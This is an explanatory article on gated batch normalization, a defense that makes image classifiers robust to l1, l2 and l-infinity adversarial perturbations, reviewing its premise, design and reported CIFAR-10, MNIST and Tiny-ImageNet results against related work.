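# Aishan Liu's gated batch normalization defense against multiple perturbation types

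## What problem was gated batch normalization built to solve?

Gated batch normalization (GBN) is a neural network layer meant to make a single image classifier resist three kinds of adversarial attack at once. Aishan Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020), when most defenses protected a classifier against one kind of attack and left it weak against others. GBN is a variant of batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers that rescales the signals passing through the network. It holds several copies of that component and sends images through different copies depending on the kind of attack.

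An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ordinarily trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.7% of the unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

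### Perturbation types and budgets

A claim of resistance means little without a limit on the attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that anyone free to move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Researchers therefore fix a way of measuring the change, called a norm, and a budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow in that norm. Three norms matter for GBN:

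- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in the image.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. For these images, Liu and colleagues set budgets of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.03 in l-infinity. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) had used the same three budgets in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

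The budgets permit very different kinds of damage. With 12 units of l1 change, an attacker can flip 12 of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1 or back, leaving conspicuous specks, but must then leave the rest alone. An l-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values by up to 0.03 each, which produces a faint texture over the whole picture. That texture has an l2 size of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66, and an l1 size of about 92, both far over budget. The specks also exceed the other two budgets, with an l-infinity size of 1 and an l2 size of about 3.5. An l2 attacker can move one value by 0.5, which exceeds the l-infinity budget, or move every value by about 0.009, which exceeds the l1 budget with a size of nearly 28. None of the three sets of permitted changes contains another, so a guarantee for one does not carry over to the others.

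### Adversarial training

The usual way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the model's loss, its measure of error, would respond to a small change in each input value. The attacker then takes a step that raises the loss, and if the step has left the permitted set, moves back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues write the l-infinity version as

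x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the perturbation budget. The step is different for other norms. In l2, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. In l1, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which makes the attack very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh devised a version that changes many values at a time. Maini and colleagues adapted it by choosing a random number of values, between 5 and 20, to change at each step.

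Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem in two layers:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the worst permitted change δ to each training image. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack has just produced. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to be rerun for every batch. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, close to the 0.03 above, the wider of their two networks kept 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% on clean images. The method provides no proof of robustness, since PGD may miss the true maximum, but it has held up while later attacks broke many cleverer defenses.

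Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks only. Maini and colleagues trained models on one perturbation type each and then attacked them with all three, and the results show what happens when the attacker picks another norm. The percentages below are shares of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. In the last column, an image counts only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

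| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| l1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The l-infinity model does poorly against sparse perturbations. The l1 model is the oddest of the three, because it did well against the l1 PGD attack it had trained on (69.1%) but collapsed under other attacks with the same budget. It failed partly because it was trained against too narrow an attack, so its failure is weaker evidence of a conflict between norms.

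Tramèr and Boneh give a reason to expect a real conflict between robustness to l-infinity and l1 attacks. They study an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input feature equals the correct label most of the time. A large number d of further features are only weakly related to the label. Each is random noise with variance 1, centred on η times the label, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any l-infinity change smaller than 1, but an l1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip that one feature. If a classifier instead adds up the weak features, an l1 attacker needs a budget that grows like √d, but an l-infinity attacker can reverse the sum by shifting each feature by 2η. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, with an l-infinity budget of 2η and an l1 budget of 2, every classifier has an error rate of at least one half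 averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They caution that this distribution is much simpler than photographs and that the theorem does not show that image classifiers must face so stark a choice.

Combining classifiers that are each robust to one perturbation type is not a reliable solution either. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two such classifiers may be robust to neither type.

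### Training against several types

In 2019, Schott and colleagues published an early remedy that replaced the usual classifier of handwritten digits with a design that had a separate image-generating model for each class. Maini and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-10 experiments because it did not scale. Other remedies kept the network and changed the adversarial examples it trained on. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two such strategies, now usually called AVG and MAX. Both begin each training step by running a separate attack for each perturbation type on every image in the batch. AVG then updates the weights on all the resulting images, to lower the average loss across types. MAX uses only the highest-loss version of each image, to lower the loss against an attacker who chooses the worst type for each one. The computation needed for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of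 types.

Maini and colleagues objected that each of these attacks is short-sighted, since an l1 attack never makes use of the room that the l2 and l-infinity budgets open up. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation per image. It works as follows:

1. Start from the current perturbation, which at first is zero.
2. Compute one candidate step for each norm, and bring each candidate back within its own budget.
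3. Keep the candidate that gives the highest loss, and repeat from there, 50 times in all on CIFAR-10.

An attack can begin with an l-infinity step, continue with an l1 step and end in whichever of the three permitted sets does the most harm. The model then trains on the final image.

Maini and colleagues also found AVG and MAX hard to tune. MAX did better than AVG on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but worse on CIFAR-10. To get good CIFAR-10 models from either one, they had to reduce the l2 budget during training from 0.5 to 0.3, and the only justification for this change was that it balanced robustness across perturbation types. MSD needed less tuning and withstood all attacks on 47.0% of images, compared with 40.6% for AVG.

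Tramèr and Boneh also found a subtler problem on MNIST, where networks trained with AVG or MAX had learned filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and an l-infinity attacker cannot raise them above the threshold, so the filters do protect against that attacker. An l1 or l2 attacker can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. This is gradient masking, and gradient-free attacks exposed it. Training on several perturbation types at once can therefore reward a network for making the training attack fail, even if the network remains vulnerable.

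AVG, MAX and MSD all send every image through the same layers, however an attacker has altered it. Liu and colleagues considered these methods' resistance to each perturbation type "far from satisfactory" and attributed part of the problem to one of the shared layers, batch normalization.

### Batch normalization and mixed inputs

Batch normalization (BN) works on one channel of a network at a time, a channel being the grid of outputs from a single filter. For each value x in the channel it computes

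x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c), and then BN(x) = γ · x̂ + β

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift β, called affine parameters, are learned along with the other weights.

During training, the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² from the current batch, over all positions in all its images. It also keeps running averages of both, moving them a small fraction of the way toward each new batch's values. At test time it uses these stored normalization statistics, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

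Batch normalization assumes that one mean and one variance describe all the inputs reasonably well. Suppose that in one channel, half the images in a batch produce values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other half produce values with mean 2 and variance 1. The pooled mean is 1 and the pooled variance is 2. After normalization, the two halves have means of about −0.7 and +0.7, each with a variance of 0.5. Neither half has the mean of 0 and variance of 1 that the layer is meant to produce, and later layers have to process two groups of values centered away from 0.

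Researchers in domain adaptation met this problem first. They adapt a classifier from one data distribution, or domain, to another, such as from product photographs to webcam pictures. The survey *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) traces this approach back to adaptive batch normalization, which kept a trained network and adjusted its BN statistics to the new domain at test time. In *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Chang, You and colleagues (2019) gave each domain its own BN branch, with separate statistics and affine parameters, while the domains shared all other weights. They hoped the branches would capture what is specific to each domain and leave the shared filters to learn what is common. Each image goes to the branch for its domain, which is easy to arrange because in domain adaptation one knows which collection an image came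 from.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2020) applied the idea to adversarial training. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and only l-infinity attacks. A network trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images kept 20.9% accuracy against a PGD attack of 2,000 steps. When they removed the clean images from training and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 39.2%. They argued that clean and adversarial images come from different domains, and that a single set of BN statistics fits the mixture poorly.

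To test this, they put the clean images back into training and gave clean and adversarial images separate BN layers. The network reached 38.3% against the same attack when it used its adversarial BN layers, nearly the score of a network trained without clean images. With its clean BN layers, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network trained on clean images alone. The stored means and variances differed markedly between the two sets of layers, even though both received input from the same filters. They also tried replacing BN with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes clean and adversarial inputs. The network trained on the mixture then reached 39.5% without separate branches. This result supports their view that BN caused the problem, but it also makes separate BN layers less necessary, since they are only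 one possible solution.

Xie and Yuille measured the two-branch network once with each set of layers, so its two good scores come from different settings. A classifier in use would have to choose between them, but Xie and Yuille acknowledge that at test time nobody knows whether an image is clean or adversarial. With three perturbation types, there are more branches to choose from. GBN tries to solve this problem by treating clean images and each perturbation type as separate domains and adding a small network, the gate, to estimate which domain an input belongs to.

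### Publication history

Liu and colleagues posted the preprint on 3 December 2020. They submitted the work to the *International Journal of Computer Vision* on 30 September 2022, and the journal accepted it on 10 August 2023. They posted a revised preprint the next day. The article appeared in the journal's June 2024 issue as *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*. Its authors were from Beihang University, Alphabet, JD Explore Academy and the University of Sydney.

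The title, the list of authors and the main claim in the abstract changed between the 2020 preprint and the journal version. In 2020 the authors wrote that GBN outperformed earlier defenses by margins of "10-20%", but in the revised abstract they replaced the figure with "large margins".

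## How does gated batch normalization work, and is its premise sound?

Gated batch normalization is based on what Liu and colleagues call the multi-domain hypothesis. Xie and Yuille treated clean and l-infinity images as two separate domains, and Liu and colleagues add l1 and l2 images as two more. Under this hypothesis, each of the four domains needs its own batch normalization (BN) branch.

### Evidence for the multi-domain hypothesis

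The 2020 preprint supports the hypothesis with an experiment and a calculation. In the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network with four parallel BN branches, one for clean images and one for each perturbation type. The branches stored different means and variances, even though they shared filters. In the first layer, however, the statistics were "almost indistinguishable".

The calculation concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products and choose a class by the sign of the total. For such a classifier, the most damaging perturbation has an exact formula in each norm. An l1 attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. An l2 attacker changes every value in proportion to its weight, and an l-infinity attacker changes every value by the full budget. Take an input of two values, weights of 3 and 4, and a budget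 of 1 in each norm:

| Norm | Worst shift | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| l2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| l-infinity | (1, 1) | 7 |

The attacker subtracts the shift from inputs of the positive class and adds it to inputs of the negative class, so all inputs of one class move together. Liu and colleagues compare the resulting distributions by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into another. Within one class, this is the length of the difference between two shifts. It is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.63, between l1 and l2, 0.45 between l2 and l-infinity, and 1 between l1 and l-infinity. All three distances are positive, so the perturbation types produce different distributions.

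This proves very little, because almost any two attacks would pass the same test. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 produces the shift (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 away from the shift the same attacker produces with a budget of 1. The l2 and l-infinity shifts are only 0.45 apart. By this standard, two budgets in the same norm are also two domains, and each would need its own branch.

The calculation also has little bearing on the quantities that BN stores. The two classes move in opposite directions, so in a batch with equal numbers of each, the shifts cancel out. The mean of each input value stays the same, and only the variances can differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether the differences inside a deep network are large enough to harm a shared BN layer.

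### Structure and training

A GBN layer replaces an ordinary BN layer. It contains four BN branches and a gate, which receives the same activations as the branches, an activation being a number that the previous layer passes on. For each image, the gate produces four weights that add up to 1, one for each kind of input. One training step runs as follows:

1. PGD attacks the current model separately in l1, l2 and l-infinity. Together with the clean images, this gives four versions of the batch.
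2. Each version passes through the network on its own. In every GBN layer it goes through the branch for its kind of input, so each branch computes its mean and variance from that kind alone and updates its stored statistics.
3. The gates learn to recognize the four kinds. The correct answers are known, because the training program made the perturbations itself. A domain prediction loss penalizes a gate for putting too little weight on the correct kind.
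4. The remaining weights of the network learn from the classification loss, summed over all four versions.

Apart from the clean images and the branches, this is close to Tramèr and Boneh's AVG, and it has the same main cost.

The domain prediction loss trains a gate to identify the perturbation type, whether or not the corresponding branch leads to the correct class. The classification loss doesn't reflect a gate's mistakes, because during training each image goes through the branch for its known perturbation type. The filters and later layers therefore learn from correctly sorted inputs.

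The gate in the first GBN layer is convolutional. It slides small learned filters across the image's activations and can respond to local patterns such as isolated specks or a faint texture. The gates in later layers are fully connected, so each of their units combines all of its inputs at once. In the first layer, local patterns are probably more useful for identifying the perturbation type than means and variances, which differ little there.

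### What the layer computes at test time

At test time every image passes through all four branches, and the gate's weights decide how much each branch contributes:

GBN(x) = g₀ · x̂₀ + g₁ · x̂₁ + g₂ · x̂₂ + g∞ · x̂∞

Here x̂₀ is the activation as normalized by the clean branch, and x̂₁, x̂₂ and x̂∞ are its values from the l1, l2 and l-infinity branches. The four g are the gate's weights. Suppose that an activation is 2.0 and that the gate considers the image most likely to carry an l-infinity perturbation. With invented statistics, and leaving out the affine parameters, the calculation is:

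| Branch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized value | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| l1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| l2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| l-infinity | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The layer passes on the sum, 0.80. During training, an l-infinity image would have gone through only its own branch and produced 0.5, so unless the gate puts nearly all its weight on the correct branch, later layers receive values somewhat different from those they were trained on. The error is larger when the gate picks the wrong branch. If it puts 0.7 on the clean branch and 0.1 on each of the others, the same activation becomes 1.70. An attacker therefore has a reason to target the gates as well as the classifier.

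The formula can be rearranged. Writing μₖ and σₖ for the stored mean and standard deviation of branch k, the output is

GBN(x) = a · x − b, where a = Σ gₖ / σₖ and b = Σ gₖ · μₖ / σₖ

In the example, a is about 1.19 and b about 1.58. At test time, a GBN layer multiplies each activation by one number and subtracts another, and both depend on the image. Separate affine parameters in each branch could produce the same kind of adjustment. But the network measures statistics from the data, whereas it learns affine parameters by reducing the loss. Under the multi-domain hypothesis, the benefit of separate branches comes from the statistics.

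### Statistics or affine parameters

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) divides domain-specific BN into three choices that earlier work had usually made together: whether to separate the domains when computing batch statistics during training, when storing statistics for test time, and when learning affine parameters. Xie and Yuille's two-branch network did all three, so its success could not show which mattered.

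Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated the effect of BN's statistics from that of its affine parameters. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on clean ImageNet images and l-infinity adversarial versions with a budget of 4/255. When both kinds of image shared all BN layers, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training. With fully separate BN layers, it was above 34%. A third network that computed one set of statistics from the mixture and kept only the affine parameters separate matched the network with fully separate layers.

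Rebuffi and colleagues also tried group normalization and layer normalization, which likewise treat each image separately. Without separate branches, these networks still lost nearly all their robustness, which suggests that mixed batch statistics are not the whole problem. They recovered it when clean and adversarial images received separate affine parameters. This conflicts with Xie and Yuille's success with group normalization. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attacks. Xie and Yuille's attacker had to push each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class, while their own could push it toward any wrong class, which is easier.

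In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the test to separate statistics with shared affine parameters. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, on equal parts clean and l-infinity adversarial images from CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. For networks with two branches, the figures below are for the adversarial branch.

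| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Clean accuracy, budget 8/255 | AutoAttack, budget 8/255 | AutoAttack, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics and affine parameters | 82.77% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
| Affine parameters only | 81.86% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Statistics only | 85.49% | 42.96% | 10.64% |

Separate affine parameters alone did nearly as well as full separation at both budgets. Separate statistics alone came close at the smaller budget but fell far behind at the larger one. Separating statistics still helped, raising accuracy at 8/255 from 7% to 43%, but the results contradict the view that separate BN layers work because their statistics are separate. The choice of attack also mattered. The network with a single set of BN layers scored 49.75% against a 10-step PGD attack, close to the fully separated network's 51.33%, and its weakness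 appeared only under AutoAttack.

In another experiment at 16/255, Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics during training, normalizing adversarial images with statistics from clean images and clean images with statistics from adversarial ones. The network withstood AutoAttack on 22.40% of images, compared with 22.51% for the ordinary arrangement. If each kind of image needed its own statistics, the swap should have lowered that accuracy substantially.

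One of their results fits this explanation less well. They repeated the training at 16/255 with a single set of affine parameters and normalization methods that don't use batch statistics. Group normalization kept 14.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and layer normalization 11.8%, far above the 0.48% of shared BN, so mixing the two kinds of image in one batch may itself do some harm. Yet instance normalization, which also works within each image, kept only 1.2%. Separate affine parameters raised all three to between 16% and 18%.

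### What the plots of stored statistics show

The main direct evidence for separate domains was Xie and Yuille's plot of the stored means and variances of their clean and adversarial BN layers in 20 channels. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that each set of BN layers also had its own affine parameters, which rescaled clean and adversarial images differently before they reached the plotted layer. The gap between the stored statistics could therefore come from the images or from the rescaling.

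To separate the two causes, they ran both kinds of image through the same affine parameters and recomputed the statistics. The gap between clean and adversarial images nearly disappeared in every layer. When they held the images fixed and changed the affine parameters, a large gap appeared. Most of the difference in the earlier plot therefore came from the network's parameters.

They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same maximum size, 16/255, on a network trained only on clean images. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, and the adversarial perturbations lowered it to zero. Both moved the means and variances about equally far from those of clean images. Such a shift is thus a poor guide to how much harm a perturbation does, which weakens the reason for building a defense around it.

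Robustness at test time also depended mainly on the affine parameters. With the adversarial affine parameters and statistics recomputed from clean images, the 8/255 network withstood AutoAttack on 46.55% of images, slightly more than with its original statistics. With the clean affine parameters, it withstood AutoAttack on none, whether the statistics were recomputed from clean or adversarial images. The statistics still have to match the parameters in use. When Zhang and colleagues copied the clean branch's stored statistics into the adversarial branch, accuracy fell to 9.16%.

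### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative to the two-domain hypothesis. They suggest that the network has two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks, and that it benefits from reserving some parameters for each. These parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers. A network with shared BN layers and two separate final classifiers behaved much like a two-branch network, although it was less robust, with 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 16/255.

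Rebuffi and colleagues had already found that a network needs very few separate parameters for clean and adversarial images. They used a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches plus one extra learned vector. Giving clean and adversarial images separate copies of that vector added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. The network correctly classified 83.56% of clean images with the clean vector and 49.87% of attacked images with the adversarial one. Without separate parameters, it had no robustness. But training on adversarial images alone gave a more robust network, which correctly classified 56.19% of attacked images.

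Like GBN, which uses gates to choose among its branches, these networks need a way to choose between their two vectors. Rebuffi and colleagues use a simpler method, applying the same fixed blend of the two vectors to every image. This gives an attacker no gate to manipulate, but the blend cannot adapt to the image. As they shifted the blend from one vector toward the other, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose smoothly. When they blended two independently trained networks instead, accuracy dropped at once. This makes it plausible that GBN can mix its branches without disrupting later layers, since its branches are also trained with shared filters.

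Another option is to do without branches. Zhang and colleagues kept a single set of BN layers and added a training penalty for predictions that differ between an image and its adversarial version. At a budget of 16/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, with 68.86% on clean images. In the same comparison, the adversarial branch of the two-branch network reached 22.51% under AutoAttack and 61.84% on clean images.

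*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) still uses the older explanation, attributing poor performance with shared BN layers to a "mixture distribution problem". Its method sends clean images through auxiliary BN layers during training, then discards those layers and classifies every test image with the adversarial ones, so it needs no gate.

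### Consequences for gated batch normalization

Zhang et al. and Rebuffi et al. studied separate parameters for clean and adversarial images. Their tests comparing statistics with affine parameters used l-infinity attacks, and they did not compare l1, l2 and l-infinity images with one another. Their results show that a difference between stored statistics is weak evidence for the multi-domain hypothesis, but they do not refute it, because the sparse specks of an l1 attack and the faint overall texture of an l-infinity attack may well differ more in their statistics than clean and l-infinity images do.

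Specialized branches can be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes a defense for video classifiers with separate BN branches for norm-bounded attacks and for physically realizable ones, which imitate changes an attacker could make to a real scene. Each branch did best on the type of input it had trained on. On an attack absent from training, the branch for the most similar group did best. These results are compatible with either explanation because they do not separate the effect of statistics from that of affine parameters. The two-task account also extends to GBN, since Tramèr and Boneh's theorem describes a setting where resisting l1 attacks conflicts with resisting l-infinity attacks, and a network might then benefit from separate parameters for each.

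Much depends on whether each of GBN's branches has its own affine parameters. The formula for BN in the 2020 preprint includes a scale and a shift, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether each branch learns its own pair. Their estimate of the layer's overhead counts only a mean and a standard deviation for each branch, which suggests that the branches share the affine parameters.

If each branch has its own affine parameters, the preprint's comparison of statistics has the same flaw as Xie and Yuille's. The nearly identical statistics in the first layer would fit that explanation, because no earlier BN layer has treated the four kinds of image differently. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that the effect of a small perturbation grows as it passes through the network. Recomputing all four sets of statistics with the same affine parameters would distinguish between these explanations.

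If the branches share their affine parameters, GBN corresponds to the network that separates only the statistics. That design worked fairly well at 8/255, close to GBN's l-infinity budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, but poorly at 16/255.

The answer also affects how much GBN relies on its gates. In the 8/255 network with shared affine parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack with the clean statistics (42.95%) as with the adversarial ones (42.96%), so sending an attacked image to the wrong branch would have barely changed accuracy. In the network with fully separate branches, the same mistake reduced accuracy from 46.19% to 0.10%.

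## How well did it resist l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks?

In the 2020 preprint, a network with GBN withstood every attack on 48.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 37.9% for the best competing defense. Its lead was wider on two other datasets.

### Design and headline results

Liu and colleagues classified MNIST digits with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-20. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes, they used the deeper ResNet-34. The MNIST perturbation budgets were 10 in l1, 2 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity, the same as in the MNIST tests by Maini and colleagues.

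For each norm, Liu and colleagues ran several attacks and reported the worst result. They also reported union accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms. This figure matters most because an attacker can choose the norm. They trained the competing defenses themselves, including AVG, MSD and a variant with two batch normalization branches.

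| Dataset | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union | Best rival's union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.2% | 93.2% | 69.1% | 68.9% | 38.9% (MSD) |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 37.9% (MSD) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.2% | 42.1% | 38.7% | 38.9% | 20.0% (two BN branches) |

GBN's lead in union accuracy is 30.0 percentage points on MNIST, 10.8 on CIFAR-10 and 18.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. The "10-20%" in the preprint's abstract matches the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results.

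GBN was weakest against l-infinity attacks on all three datasets, and these attacks account for nearly all of its failures. On CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images were classified correctly under the l-infinity attacks but misclassified under an l1 or l2 attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every attack) is slightly higher than l-infinity accuracy, which is impossible if both figures come from the same attacks on the same images.

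### Accuracy on clean images

GBN classified 80.7% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the same network without a defense. A nine-point loss is common in adversarial training. The larger networks that Maini and colleagues trained with MAX, AVG and MSD scored between 81.0% and 84.6%.

GBN might have been expected to keep more of its clean accuracy, since it has a separate branch for clean images. Xie and Yuille's two-branch network lost none, but they selected the branch by hand, whereas GBN relies on gates that sometimes misclassify clean images as attacked. The very small size of ResNet-20 may also contribute, because its filters have to handle four kinds of input. Testing GBN on clean images with the clean branch selected by hand would show how much of the loss comes from the gates.

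### Comparison with results published elsewhere

The size of GBN's lead over MSD depends on whose MSD figures one uses. In their own paper, Maini and colleagues reported union accuracies of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on MNIST, at the same budgets. Liu and colleagues trained their own MSD networks and measured 37.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.9% on MNIST. Against the original figures, GBN's lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0 to 10.5 on MNIST.

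The networks differed in size, which may explain much of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used a version of ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, while a standard ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million. Larger networks usually gain more from adversarial training. On this view, the fair comparison is the preprint's, which used the same small network for both defenses, and it counts in GBN's favor that it matched a much larger model.

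Tuning is another possible cause, especially on MNIST. Maini and colleagues trained many MNIST networks with different settings and found that only about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, and only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40%. An MSD score of 38.9% could therefore reflect the limits of LeNet or an unlucky choice of settings.

The two papers also used different sets of attacks, which can change a score considerably. Maini and colleagues tested the same MSD network on MNIST twice. Its union accuracy was 65.2% with a smaller set of attacks, each run once, and 58.4% with their full set and ten random restarts per attack.

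A lead of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 is also too small to mean much statistically. Maini and colleagues ran their attacks on the first 1,000 test images, and an accuracy of 47.0% on a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points.

On MNIST, GBN withstood l2 attacks on 93.2% of images, although it had to defend against all three perturbation types. A network that Maini and colleagues trained against l2 attacks alone withstood them on only 69.2%. The network trained only for l2 should normally do better against those attacks, especially since it was larger than the LeNet used with GBN. Either GBN resists l2 perturbations on MNIST far better than adversarial training aimed directly at them, or the l2 attacks used against it were too weak.

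The CIFAR-10 results are less surprising. GBN's 49.9% accuracy against l-infinity attacks is close to the 50.7% that Maini and colleagues measured for a network trained only against those attacks. GBN scored higher against l1 and l2 attacks than any of the networks they trained against a single norm, but so did Maini and colleagues' MSD network.

Later research gives a sense of how much a new method tends to gain. *S2O* (2026) introduces a training penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights and adds it to an existing defense against all three norms. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness with AutoAttack in each norm. With budgets of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 2/255 in l-infinity, union accuracy was 59.9% with the penalty, 59.1% without it and 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's method. With larger budgets of 1.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity, the figures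 were 37.5%, 37.1% and 35.6%.

GBN's l2 budget matches the first of these settings, and its l-infinity budget of 0.03 (7.65/255) is close to the second, so the scores are not directly comparable with GBN's 48.7%. Still, the newest method in *S2O* improves on Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 strategy by only two to four points, much less than the 10.8-point lead over MSD that Liu and colleagues reported for GBN.

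### Layer placement and gate accuracy

GBN can replace one or many BN layers. When Liu and colleagues put it at different depths in ResNet-20, the network was more robust with GBN near the input than in deeper layers.

The gates were also more accurate near the input. On CIFAR-10, the gate in the first layer identified the kind of input correctly about 80–89% of the time. Accuracy fell to 63–69% in the last layer, still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four kinds.

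Several things could cause this decline. Only the first gate is convolutional, so part of the difference may come from its design. Later layers may also discard the fine detail that distinguishes perturbation types, because their purpose is to identify the object in the picture. GBN itself may contribute too. Each branch shifts and rescales its own kind of input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a layer that works as intended removes some of the differences that the next gate could have used.

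These findings fit poorly with the idea that GBN works by giving each kind of input its own statistics. The first layer has the most accurate gate, but its branches have almost identical statistics, so if they also share their affine parameters, choosing the right branch matters least there. The statistics differ more in deeper layers, so the choice should matter more, but in those layers the gates make more mistakes and GBN gives less robustness.

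Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of using the gate's weights. Soft gating is the standard weighted sum, while hard gating uses only the branch with the largest weight. In the worked example of a GBN layer, hard gating would change the output from 0.80 to 0.5, but the two versions were almost equally robust.

There are two likely explanations. The gates may put nearly all their weight on one branch, which makes soft and hard gating effectively the same calculation. Or the later layers may be insensitive to moderate changes in their input, so the exact mixture matters little. The second explanation would also explain why the network performs well even though its last gate is so often wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in their network with separate statistics and shared affine parameters, where using the wrong statistics barely changed accuracy.

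A more direct test would be to replace the gates' choices with the correct branch, then with a random one, and measure robustness in both cases. If the correct branch gave much higher accuracy than the gates' choices, better gates would be worth building. If a random branch did almost as well as the gates, the gain would have to come from something else in the training, such as processing each kind of input in a separate batch.

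### A norm left out of training

A real attacker may use a perturbation type that the defender did not prepare for. To test GBN in this situation, Liu and colleagues left one norm out of training and then attacked the network in that norm with PGD. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | GBN trained on all three norms | GBN without the attacked norm | AVG trained on all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
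| l2 PGD | 69.5% | 41.8% | 59.2% |
| l1 PGD | 58.5% | 40.9% | 47.4% |

GBN lost 27.7 points against l2 attacks and 17.6 against l1 attacks, and fell below AVG in both cases. The comparison favors AVG, which had trained on the norm in question while GBN had not. A fairer test would leave that norm out of AVG's training too.

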